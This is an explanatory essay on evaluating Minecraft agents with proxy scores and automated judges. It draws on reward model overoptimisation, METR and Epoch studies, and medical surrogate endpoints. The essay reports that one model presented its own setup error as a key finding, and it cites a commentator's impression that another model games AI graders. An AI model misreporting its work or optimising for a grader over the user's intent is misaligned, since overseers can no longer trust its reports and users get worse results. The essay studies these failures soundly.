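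How an attempt is presented to the judge also matters. *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares AI agents on real websites, gives its judge a written record of each agent's steps, a short animation of the screen, or both. On 25 tasks, GPT-4o agreed with people 79% of the time with the written record alone, 68% with both and 48% with the animation alone, although its reported confidence was higher with the animation. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a developer should try several ways of presenting a Minecraft attempt before settling on video.

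Asking the judge for facts instead of an opinion may make its verdicts easier to check. *PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo et al., 2026) evaluates agents on 5,734 video games that have no common reward. Its judge, a small open model, lists visible events, such as a rising score or a new area, and when each happened. A fixed rule then converts the list into one of five levels, from no progress to a completed game. On 60 videos, the judge came within one level of a human rating 90.4% of the time, and two people came within one level of each other 93.0% of the time. One level out of five is a wide margin, so these figures can't show whether the judge would detect a small improvement.

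For houses, a developer could check for similar events: the first wall, a closed roof, a door, damage to a neighbouring building. The rule would still leave out whether the house suits the village, and most of the tests above give little information about matters of taste. The closest figure is for creativity in *MCU*, on which people agreed less with each other. Milani and colleagues propose automated evaluation to supplement BASALT's human judges, not replace them. A developer can also use their stored comparisons to check how often a new judge agrees with people on BASALT's own videos.

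### The measurements beside the shovel task

The shovel score has the opposite weakness to most of these measurements. It is hard to fake, but it says nothing directly about houses.

| Measurement | Cost | What it covers on the house task | How an agent can score well without building well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour counts | Almost nothing | Obvious failures, such as placing no blocks | Very easily, by clicking at the air |
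| Prediction error | One pass through the held-out recordings | How closely the agent copies people, step by step | By copying the routine steps and missing the few that matter |
| RACE score | The same, plus computing the tolerances and choosing settings | The same, with more weight on errors people rarely make | With mistakes inside the tolerance, or in the keys the score leaves out |
| Learned reward model | Training the model, plus demonstrations or human answers | Whatever distinguished the clips it learned from | Easily, if the agent trains on it |
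| Automated judge | From a fraction of a cent to about 60 cents per verdict, plus some human answers to check it | Most of the written task, with small details and taste the least certain | By looking finished on video, more easily if the agent trains on the judge |
| Shovel task | Computer time, about three hours for 200 episodes on one simulator | Nothing directly | By being good at mining and crafting |

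## How a good proxy score can mislead

A developer can double the rate at which an agent finds diamonds, and the agent may still build houses just as badly. The proxy may exercise abilities that the real task doesn't need, or measure only part of what makes an attempt good. Developers may also tune so hard on the proxy that a higher score no longer indicates a better agent, or forget that the score was meant to help them improve the agent at the real task.

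### Abilities the shovel task leaves out

BASALT's judges give an overall verdict on each pair of videos and answer six to ten specific questions about it, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues list all 32 questions. The table sorts them by ability and compares them with what a shovel agent has to do.

| Ability | Questions to the judges | In the shovel task |
|---|---|---|
| Moving efficiently | 2 | Needed throughout |
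| Searching for caves or animals | 6 | Needed, but for trees, stone and ore |
| Building the right thing with blocks or water | 6 | Barely needed: the agent sets down a crafting table and a furnace |
| Choosing a good location | 4 | Not needed |
| Catching and penning animals | 3 | Not needed |
| Matching a style and looking good | 2 | Not needed |
| Leaving the village unharmed | 2 | Not needed |
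| Taking the picture and stopping at the right moment | 3 | Not needed |
| Seeming human | 4 | Not needed |
| Mining | 0 | Needed for four of the thirteen rewards |
| Crafting and smelting in menus | 0 | Needed for the other nine |

Only eight of the 32 questions are about moving and searching, which a shovel agent practises all the time. None are about mining or crafting, which together earn all the points on the shovel task.

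Some actions that help in the proxy task are forbidden or count as harm in the target tasks. A diamond agent has to dig down, but FindCave forbids digging down from the surface to find a cave. A shovel agent earns the same point for a log from the wall of a village house as for one from a tree, but in BuildVillageHouse, taking a log from a house counts as harm.

All the agents in the 2022 competition could get around the world. Milani and colleagues report that they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and whether their actions were coherent. The shovel task hardly tests block placement, but it is a better test of coherence because an agent has to carry out a long sequence of steps in the right order to reach a diamond.

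### How GoUp won

GoUp's winning entry best illustrates the mismatch. The team noticed that in all four BASALT tasks, the agent walks around, looks for a target and then does something there. They used machine learning for the walking and looking and wrote scripts for most of the rest.

For the walking, they trained VPT further on the FindCave demonstrations. For the looking, they labelled images from the demonstration videos by hand and trained a separate network for each target:

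| Target | Labelled images |
|---|---|
| Caves and holes | 10,000 |
| Flat ground | 10,000 (half of them showing flat ground) |
| Animals | 4,000 |
| Mountain tops | 1,750 (250 of them showing a mountain top) |

When the network predicted that the ground was flat, a script checked by moving the agent and comparing images from before and after the move. If the ground was uneven, the agent dug or placed blocks to level it, and if that failed, it walked on and tried elsewhere. Other scripts then built the house, with separate routines for pillars, walls and doors. Between routines, the program detected straight lines in the image and used them to turn the agent the right way.

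GoUp won the house task by a wide margin, but almost none of the work that gave it that lead would have raised its score on the shovel task. A flat-ground detector and a routine for doors don't help an agent get diamonds, although the cave detector might have helped a little, because caves often expose ore. GoUp's house agent had no routine for crafting a pickaxe, so it would probably have scored close to zero on the shovel task, and anyone using that task to choose which entries to develop further would have dropped it.

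A researcher could fairly reply that the shovel task is meant for comparing learning methods, and that GoUp won with hand-written scripts. In that case, a shovel score can only help to choose between methods that learn both tasks in the same way.

The VPT models seem to show the mismatch too, though the evidence compares two different agents. The one trained with a reward matched people at finding diamonds. The BASALT baseline, built on a model from the same family, finished far below the human experts, but it had only copied demonstrations. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the diamond finder would do if someone trained it to build.

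A developer can look for this kind of failure by checking which items the improvement came from. If a change makes the agent better at cutting logs or crafting the wooden pickaxe, it may have improved the agent's basic control of the game, which the agent also needs for building houses. If the gain appears only at iron and diamond, the change has probably improved its mining instead.

### Measures that see part of the result

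A partial measure of the real task can also mislead. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at close to the human rate, but judges who saw the whole attempt rated it well below the humans. Someone who measured only the waterfall rate would have concluded that the task was nearly solved.

The difference came from what the yes-or-no question doesn't measure. Pouring a bucket of water takes one click, and the resulting waterfall counts whether it falls down a cliff or into a ditch. Milani and colleagues report that GoUp's agent did worse than the humans on every other question about the waterfall task.

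A low success rate can make an agent look worse than it is. On FindCave, GoUp's agent often failed to find a cave, but the judges thought it was reasonably good at searching and at reaching places where caves were likely. Milani and colleagues suspect that the cave detector was the weak point. A developer who saw only the success rate might have thrown out the part of the agent that searched well.

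Another partial measure is whether the agent harmed the village. An agent that presses random keys scores well on this question because it rarely does anything. Milani and colleagues recommend checking the random agent's score on every question, since it should do badly on all of them except harm. This test is easy to run and also works for automatic measurements. If an agent that does nothing scores well, the measurement mostly reflects inactivity.

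Milani and colleagues also ran software over the judges' written reasons to sort them into positive, neutral and negative. They did this to study the judges and never proposed it as a score for agents, but it shows how convincing a weak measure can look:

| Agent | Average score from the judges | Positive reasons in its comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 92% |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 92% |
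| GoUp | 0.73 | 74% |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 66% |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | 65% |
| Random agent | −1.35 | 63% |

The share of positive reasons can mislead a developer even though it never contradicts the judges' order. Only the differences between a human and a program are large enough to rule out chance. The judges easily told the baseline from the random agent, but the difference in tone between the two could well be luck (p = 0.74). A developer usually works with agents in the lower half of this table, where the measure provides almost no information.

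### Tuning too hard

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government tries to use them for control. The modern version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

In the mildest form of the problem, the proxy score exaggerates the gain, but testing more settings still improves the real task. Suppose the shovel score and the quality of the houses both follow bell curves across the settings a developer tests, with a correlation of 0.5. If the developer picks the setting with the best shovel score out of 25, that score will on average be 1.97 standard deviations above its mean, but the quality of the houses will be only 0.98 above its own. With 1,000 settings, the figures are 3.24 and 1.62, so the houses are better, though the shovel score still exaggerates the gain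 by a factor of two.

The arithmetic holds only if the correlation stays at 0.5, and a long search can break it by finding settings unlike the ordinary ones in which the developer observed it. On the shovel task, an agent that already finds diamonds can more than double its total by learning one recipe. A search for higher scores will therefore favour any setting that teaches the recipe, even though knowing the recipe doesn't help an agent build houses.

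In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a proxy score stops tracking the score it stands in for. They used language models, but their set-up resembles the simulated judge described earlier. A large reward model replaced the human judges and compared pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those comparisons, then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking how the large one rated its answers.

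At first both ratings rose. After a while the large model's rating levelled off and then fell, while the small model's rating went on rising. When the researchers optimised by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest rating, the true gain followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the distance the selection has moved the language model from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for the best of n answers is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2:

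| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Choosing among a million answers gives a worse result than choosing among 1,400, even though the proxy score is higher. With reinforcement learning, the formula has β ln d instead of βd, but the true gain also rises and then falls.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A BASALT finalist could collect about 900 answers per task, which may be too few, though the threshold may not carry over from judging text to judging Minecraft clips.

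*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell, often before training had gone through the data once.

Over-optimisation is hard to detect using the proxy task alone. Testing the chosen agent on new seeds exposes a lucky score, but an agent that has learned to exploit the shovel reward will exploit it on new seeds too. The developer therefore needs at least one measurement from the house task that plays no part in choosing settings. Over-optimisation shows up as a shovel score that keeps rising through several rounds of tuning while the house-task measurement stays flat or gets worse.

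### When people chase the score

People working on a proxy can start to tailor their methods to it, even without any automatic search. ObtainDiamond, the older diamond task, was meant to test whether agents could learn a long task from pixels. Milani and colleagues write that many earlier techniques were said to solve it, but that these successes often depended on giving the agent the game's full internal state, restricting its actions by hand or simplifying the game itself. Each change is a sensible way to get diamonds, but makes much less sense when the goal is a method that learns from pixels.

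BASALT's evaluation rules are partly a response to this problem. Agents may use only the pixels, nobody may modify the environment, and any restriction on the available actions must apply to every method in the comparison.

The competitions had a similar problem with their own rankings. The organisers remark that contestants can usually reach a high place "without meaningfully following the intent". BASALT was meant to encourage methods that learn from human feedback, but a team that relied heavily on scripts won it in 2022. The organisers could have banned scripts, as the research track of the Diamond competition did, but they would have had to police the line between a script and a legitimate method. They allowed everything and gave separate prizes for research.

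One of these went to KAIROS, which followed the intended approach closely. Its agent learned partly by imitating the demonstrations and partly from a reward model trained on people's choices between videos of its attempts. It finished ninth of eleven, with an average score of −0.36, slightly below the baseline. The human ranking is therefore itself a proxy for progress in learning from feedback, and someone who uses a shovel score as evidence of that progress is relying on both proxies.

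More research on the same four tasks could make this worse. Milani and colleagues warn that publishing all the data and code may lead researchers to overfit to these tasks and produce a "false signal of progress". They recommend developing more tasks that no program can score.

As this drift happens, a team that adopted the shovel task to save time starts to put the shovel score at the top of its results and postpones the evaluation with judges. It keeps a change because the score went up, although nobody can explain how the change would help the agent build a house.

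### Code that passes its tests

In software development, passing a project's tests is a much closer proxy for the real goal than the shovel task is for building a house. A program can run the tests on new code and immediately report whether it works, but the project's maintainers must judge whether the code is good enough to add.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with code review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but on review none of it was ready to add to the project as it stood. The usual faults were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality. METR estimated that even the code that passed would need another 20 to 30 minutes of a person's work, about a third of the time an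 experienced developer would take to do the whole task.

In a 2026 follow-up, METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 pieces of AI-written code for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code by running tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed the tests. They also approved only 68% of the human-written code they reviewed, all of which their projects had previously accepted, and the estimate of one half is adjusted for this.

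The agents in the follow-up had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments from the maintainer and fix the problems. Some of the rejected code would probably have been accepted after a few comments and fixes, so the results don't show that the agents couldn't write good code, only that a developer who reads a pass rate as the share of finished work will greatly overestimate that share.

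The tests don't check whether code suits the code around it or follows the project's conventions. They are like a program that checks whether a BASALT house has walls and a door, but not whether it fits its surroundings.

### Office work and a benchmark index

The models in METR's studies are now old, and newer ones do far better on benchmarks. But a study by the research group Epoch AI shows that the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work still exists. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for general ability. Its staff also gave models tasks from their own jobs.

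Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account, roughly the background information a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help.

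In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored AI models' work by the share of checklist points it met, using the standard that Epoch applies to its own staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The paper counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

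They also warn against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier items on the checklist. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have recognised a mistake in the set-up. That mistake undermined the conclusions, however tidy the rest of the work was.

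Small differences on the index did not predict these results. In October GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 166, but the two had similar averages on the tasks. Those averages are imprecise because each model attempted each of the 11 tasks only once. A single attempt that scores 30% when it might have scored 80% lowers a model's average by 4.5 points, so there could still be a real difference between the two models.

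In November, Epoch tested newer models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, and the newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on real Epoch work, and none of the six met the employee standard. Epoch AI acknowledges that a value on the index is abstract by itself. No point on the scale marks where a model becomes good enough for a job, so a manager can't use a record score to decide whether to hand over the work.

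Several of the failures described above could explain why high benchmark scores did not carry over. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models to do well on them. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. Two models can also reach the same total score with different strengths, and a job may need only one of those strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

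In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi suggests an explanation closer to Goodhart's law, namely that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, drawn largely from users' reactions, and it would need a controlled test. If it is right, a developer who scores Minecraft videos with an automated judge should expect the same problem in an agent trained on that judge.

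### What a misleading proxy can still do

Even when a proxy can't rank finished agents, it can still reveal that something is broken. If a developer trains the same agent five times with different random seeds, and one copy reaches an iron pickaxe while the other four never cut a log, the training is unstable. On the house task, the developer would probably not notice this instability or a coding error.

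Low scores also need careful interpretation. Code that fails a fair test of something the project needs is faulty, because working code is part of the goal. But making a shovel is not part of building a house, so a low shovel score counts against a method only if it was supposed to learn the shovel task. By that standard, the unstable agent has a real problem, but GoUp's scripts do not.

A proxy can also measure large differences correctly but get small ones wrong. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. In the October round, they also did worse on Epoch's own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that they struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

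The newest models also complete substantially more projects than earlier ones on the Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The index has no automatic score. People compare each AI-made freelance project with one that a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success only if it is at least as good.

For a developer who wants an agent to build houses, a rise in the diamond rate from 0% to 10% matters more than a rise from 10% to 12%. The larger rise probably means the agent has learned to see, move and follow a sequence of steps, while the smaller one may come from a slightly better way of digging.

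## Testing a proxy and dividing the evaluation budget

A developer can test the shovel task as a proxy by training several versions of a method on both the shovel task and the house task, then checking whether the versions that do well on one also do well on the other. The 2022 competition leaves the shovel task untested as a proxy for house-building, because Milani and colleagues give human ratings for eleven teams on the four real tasks but no shovel scores for the same teams. Even with those scores, a best-of-20 measure would have been too coarse to help.

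The 2022 ratings show how well one real task predicts another, which gives a rough idea of how well the shovel task might predict the real tasks.

### Measuring agreement between two tasks

Suppose people have judged n versions of an agent on the real task, and the developer has a proxy score for each. Three numbers describe how well the proxy did:

- Rank correlation compares the two orders. If d is the difference between a version's two ranks, then ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) when there are no ties.
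- The hit rate is how often the proxy's top few picks include the version that is really best.
- Regret is the real quality the developer gives up by taking the proxy's top pick. Dividing it by the gap between the best and worst versions puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

As an example, suppose a developer had used the FindCave ratings from 2022 as a proxy for the house ratings.

| Team | FindCave rank | House rank | d² |
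|---|---|---|---|
| UniTeam | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GoUp | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| voggite | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| TheRealMiners | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| corianas | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Miner007 | 6 | 11 | 25 |
| Li_and_Ivan | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| JustATry | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| yamato.kataoka | 9 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| KAIROS | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| KABasalt | 11 | 8 | 9 |

The last column adds up to 125.5, so ρ = 1 − 753/1,320 = 0.43, and the one tie barely changes the result. The top FindCave team, UniTeam, scored 0.04 on the house task, while the best house-builder, GoUp, scored 1.11. A developer who picked the top FindCave team would have lost 1.07 points out of a range of 1.63, which is a regret of 0.66. But GoUp was second on FindCave, so a developer who kept the top three teams would still have had it.

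The same calculation for every pair of tasks gives these rank correlations:

| | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| MakeWaterfall | | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Animal pen | | | 0.53 |

The average is 0.49. The waterfall task predicts the house task best, perhaps because both require the agent to choose a good spot and put something there. All four tasks share a game, controls, a pretrained model and a pool of judges. The shovel task shares all of these except the judges, and it mostly requires other abilities, so a correlation with the house task well above 0.5 would be surprising.

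### Why a few agents can't pin the number down

A correlation from eleven teams is very uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval around 0.43 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. With eight versions and a measured correlation of 0.7, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.94.

The result also depends heavily on which agents are in the sample:

| Agents in the comparison | Correlation between FindCave and house |
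|---|---|
| Eleven teams, two human experts, the baseline and the random agent | 0.74 |
| Eleven teams | 0.43 |
| The same teams without GoUp and UniTeam | −0.03 |

Almost any proxy will score an expert above a random agent, so including both in the test makes the proxy look good. Among the nine lower teams, FindCave scores gave no information about house-building scores. A developer should therefore test a proxy on versions that differ about as much as the ones it will later be used to choose between. The versions must still differ enough for judges to notice, which rules out near-identical checkpoints.

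A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked checkpoint is the best one. In the simulated tests of *RACE*, where the average correlation on held-out demonstrations was 0.83, the top-ranked of 12 checkpoints was the true best in only 44% of training runs. The top three included the best in 75% of runs and the top five in 95%, compared with 25% and 42% for three or five checkpoints picked at random.

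Missing the best checkpoint often makes little difference, though. On one pouring task, the top pick was never the true best in ten runs, but its regret was only 12% of the range between the best and worst checkpoints, because several were nearly as good as the best. Regret is usually the most useful of the three numbers for choosing an agent.

### Does raising the proxy raise the real result?

The developer needs to know whether a change that raises the shovel score will also produce better houses, and even a reliable correlation between scores doesn't establish that.

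Medical researchers face the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements, such as blood tests, that stand in for outcomes patients care about, such as survival. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide could suppress the extra beats, so doctors hoped they would also prevent deaths.

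The trial enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had already suppressed, then gave some of them the drug and others a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to reduce, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs as on placebo, even though the surrogate had improved in every patient enrolled.

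Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict rule for avoiding such mistakes. A test that looks for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The main condition is that once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

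For the shovel task, this means that two agents with the same shovel score should build equally good houses, however the agents were developed. GoUp's scripted house-builder is a likely counterexample, because it would probably have scored close to zero on the shovel task. The condition is also hard to establish. A reporting guideline for clinical trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

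Without this condition, even a perfect correlation can mislead, as *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows with a simple graph. For a made-up example in Minecraft, suppose that agents trained with method A always earn a house rating of half the number of shovel items they collect, while agents trained with method B earn 0.8 times the number. The two scores are perfectly correlated within each method. If A's agents average 10 items and B's average 8, A has the better shovel score, but B has the better average house rating, 6.4 to A's 5.0.

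The paper also gives a real case in which a surrogate, cholesterol, worked for one kind of drug and failed for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart disease. Hormone replacement therapy with estrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but a large trial found that it increased heart disease. Similarly, a developer who has shown that better learning rates help on both the shovel and the house should not assume that a better crafting routine will also help on both.

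### Patients, trials and changes

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a measure that predicts patients' outcomes but barely predicts a treatment's effect on those outcomes. Doctors often treat breast cancer with drugs before surgery, and some patients have no cancer left by the time they have the operation. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining cancer relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across trials, however, a drug's effect on the share of patients with no remaining cancer explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

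Other surrogates pass the test. In eight trials of a drug treatment for one type of early breast cancer, the effect on relapse-free time explained 85% of the variation in the effect on survival. Using relapse-free time also roughly halved the wait for an answer, since a fifth of the patients had relapsed or died after about six years, while a fifth had died after about 13.

Buyse and colleagues explain how a surrogate can predict individual outcomes without predicting the effects of treatment. Patients with milder disease tend to respond better and live longer, so response and survival can be correlated even if improving the response doesn't lengthen survival. Differences between teams could similarly explain part of the correlation between FindCave and the house task. A team with more time and skill will probably do well on both, even if making an agent better at finding caves doesn't help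 it build houses.

Treatments can also affect survival directly, for example through toxic side effects. Doctors often give stronger treatment to patients who respond badly, which can hide a real link between response and survival. A developer who spends an extra week repairing whichever version has the worst shovel score would obscure the comparison in the same way.

A developer can test changes directly, which is much easier with agents than with patients. The developer makes eight versions of one agent, each with a single change, such as half the demonstrations, a shorter memory or a different loss, and trains each one from scratch on both the shovel task and the house task. The starting point, the developer and the amount of work are the same throughout, so the rank correlation across the versions shows whether changes that help on the shovel task also help on the house task.

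Judging the starting agent and its eight versions with 90 comparisons each, as in 2022, takes 9 × 90 / 2 = 405 answers, since each answer compares two agents. At $4.87 an answer, that costs about $1,970. On the house task, only about 50 of each agent's 90 comparisons will be decisive, enough to detect a version that wins 70% of the time but not one that wins 55%. The changes therefore need to be large, and should include some that the developer expects to make the agent worse.

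A proxy that passes this test can stop working later. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time before the disease got worse was an excellent surrogate for survival in ten early trials. Treatments' effects on this time explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival, but in a later analysis of 22 trials, they explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the growing number of effective follow-up treatments weakened the link. Similarly, test results from agents built on VPT might not apply to language-model agents that use ready-made tools.

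A failure also applies only to the tasks tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result to heart conditions the trial didn't cover. Similarly, a shovel task that doesn't predict how well agents build houses may still be a good proxy for another long task that involves crafting.

### How much a weak proxy is worth

Suppose a developer has ten random candidate settings and can only use the proxy to choose among them. If real quality follows a bell curve, the best of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the proxy has a correlation r with real quality, the candidate with the highest proxy score is on average about 1.54r standard deviations above the mean in real quality.

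Alternatively, the developer can keep the proxy's top three candidates and pay people to choose the best of them. The top three average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, and so 1.07r on real quality. Choosing the best of the three then adds 0.85 times whatever spread is left between them. The total is approximately

1.07r + 0.85√(1 − 0.71r²)

| Correlation r | Take the proxy's top pick | Judges choose from the proxy's top three |
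|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| 0.43 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.52 |

At r = 0.43, shortlisting nearly doubles the gain, reaching about 80% of what perfect judging of all ten candidates would achieve. Rating three finalists with 90 comparisons each takes 135 answers and costs about $660, compared with 450 answers and $2,190 for rating all ten.

In the first row of the table, having people judge three candidates chosen at random gains 0.85 even though the proxy is worthless. Doing better without judges would require a proxy with a correlation above 0.55. None of the correlations between FindCave and the other real tasks is clearly above this level, so a developer who knows nothing about the shovel task's validity should not use it to make the final choice.

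These gains are upper limits because they assume that the judges always recognise the best of the three. Real candidates may not follow a bell curve. On the 2022 house task, GoUp was far ahead of the other ten teams, so almost all of the gain came from having GoUp on the shortlist.

### Simulators as proxies in robotics

Robotics researchers have developed more careful ways of combining tests that take little effort with tests that take a lot. Running a real robot is slow, but it is often easy to see whether, for example, it put an apple in a bowl. In BASALT's Minecraft tasks, running the agent is easy, but judging the result takes a lot of work.

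Simulators are the usual cheap substitute for real robots. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes how one simulator, SIMPLER, reduces the differences from reality. Its designers measured the real system to set the simulated physics, and edited images to make the simulated scene look like the real one. SIMPLER's ranking of several general-purpose robot models matched the ranking from real trials. PolaRiS, a 2025 system, also recreates real scenes in simulation to test such models.

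These simulators have a big advantage over the shovel task because the simulated robot attempts the same task as the real one. If the simulated result is wrong, some part of the simulation, such as friction or lighting, is inaccurate, and the designers can try to fix it.

Even a good simulator can have a consistent error, and running it more times doesn't remove that error. Researchers therefore use a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones.

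### Correcting many cheap scores with a few costly ones

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a technique called control variates. Let F be the costly score and G the cheap one. The researchers measure both on n attempts and measure only G on k more. Their estimate of the average costly score is

(mean of F on the n attempts) − β × (mean of G on those n attempts − mean of G on the k others)

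If the cheap score is unusually high on the n attempts, they were probably easier than average, so the formula lowers the estimate. The number β sets the size of the correction, and the best choice depends on how closely the two scores are related. With that choice, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where ρ is now the ordinary correlation between the two scores. The saving depends on ρ², so a cheap score with a correlation of 0.3 removes at most 9% of the variance.

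Badithela and colleagues use prediction-powered inference, a closely related method. Its basic form is the earlier formula with β fixed at 1. The researcher averages all the cheap scores and adds the average difference between costly and cheap scores on the attempts that have both. For example, if an automated judge accepts 50% of 1,000 houses, but its acceptance rate is 8 percentage points higher than people's on the 100 houses that both have judged, the estimate is 42%. If the two kinds of score have the same spread, this method gives a more precise estimate than the costly scores alone only when the correlation between the two is above about 0.5.

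| Method and setting | Correlation | Costly trials needed without and with the cheap ones |
|---|---|---|
| Control variates: distance to the nearest vehicle, real driving at intersections | 0.995 | 807 → 138 |
| Control variates: simple driving simulation used to predict a fuller one | 0.79 | 715 → 350 |
| Control variates: how accurately a four-legged robot follows speed commands | 0.07 | 200 → 200 |
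| Prediction-powered inference: robot arms handling objects | not stated | 20–25% fewer |

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 50 of the real trials to train a small model that predicted the real score from the simulated one and the speed command. The correlation rose to 0.62, and they calculate that 145 real trials would then be as informative as 200. Including the 50 training trials brings the total to 195, which saves only five. The approach makes more sense if the training data already exist.

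Badithela and colleagues report a smaller saving than the best driving result, but their method gives a stronger guarantee because its confidence intervals hold for any number of trials and don't assume a bell curve. They describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. To limit the damage in such cases, one version of their method sets aside a quarter of the allowed error rate for an interval that uses only real trials.

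In BASALT, the scores that supplement human ratings would come from an automated judge that watches the same house videos as the people. The shovel score is unsuitable because there is no reason to expect an agent's luck in a shovel episode to correlate with its luck in building a house. At the correlations GPT-4o reached in the *MCU* tests, 0.78 for progress and 0.63 for creativity, adding 1,000 automated scores to 100 human scores would give an estimate about as precise as 224 human scores alone for progress and 156 for creativity.

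The same idea works for comparing two agents. If an automated judge agrees with people on 80% of decisive pairs, the correlation between their verdicts is about 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. With very many automated verdicts, detecting a 60% win rate takes about 194 × (1 − 0.6²) = 124 decisive human answers instead of 194. On the house task, this saves around $600 out of $1,700.

### Stopping early

A developer can also save money by stopping a comparison as soon as the result is clear, but this isn't safe with an ordinary statistical test. Someone who runs a 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result will report a difference about 14% of the time when none exists.

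Sequential tests let the developer check results repeatedly. In the classical version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the developer keeps a running total. To distinguish a useless change (a 50% win rate) from a real improvement (60%), the developer adds ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 when the new version wins, subtracts 0.223 when it loses, and ignores draws. The developer keeps the change if the total reaches 3.47 and drops it if the total reaches −1.58. These limits give a 2.5% chance of keeping a useless change and a 20% chance of missing a real improvement, the same as in the fixed-size test used earlier for human comparisons.

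| True situation | Fixed-size test | Sequential test, on average | Average cost on the house task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is a real improvement | 194 decisive answers | 122 | $1,060 instead of $1,700 |
| The change does nothing | 194 decisive answers | 71 | $620 instead of $1,700 |

Eight losses in a row are enough to drop a change. This is valuable because most changes a developer tries are probably useless, and the test costs the least for those. A comparison can occasionally need more than 194 answers, so the developer should set aside some money for that.

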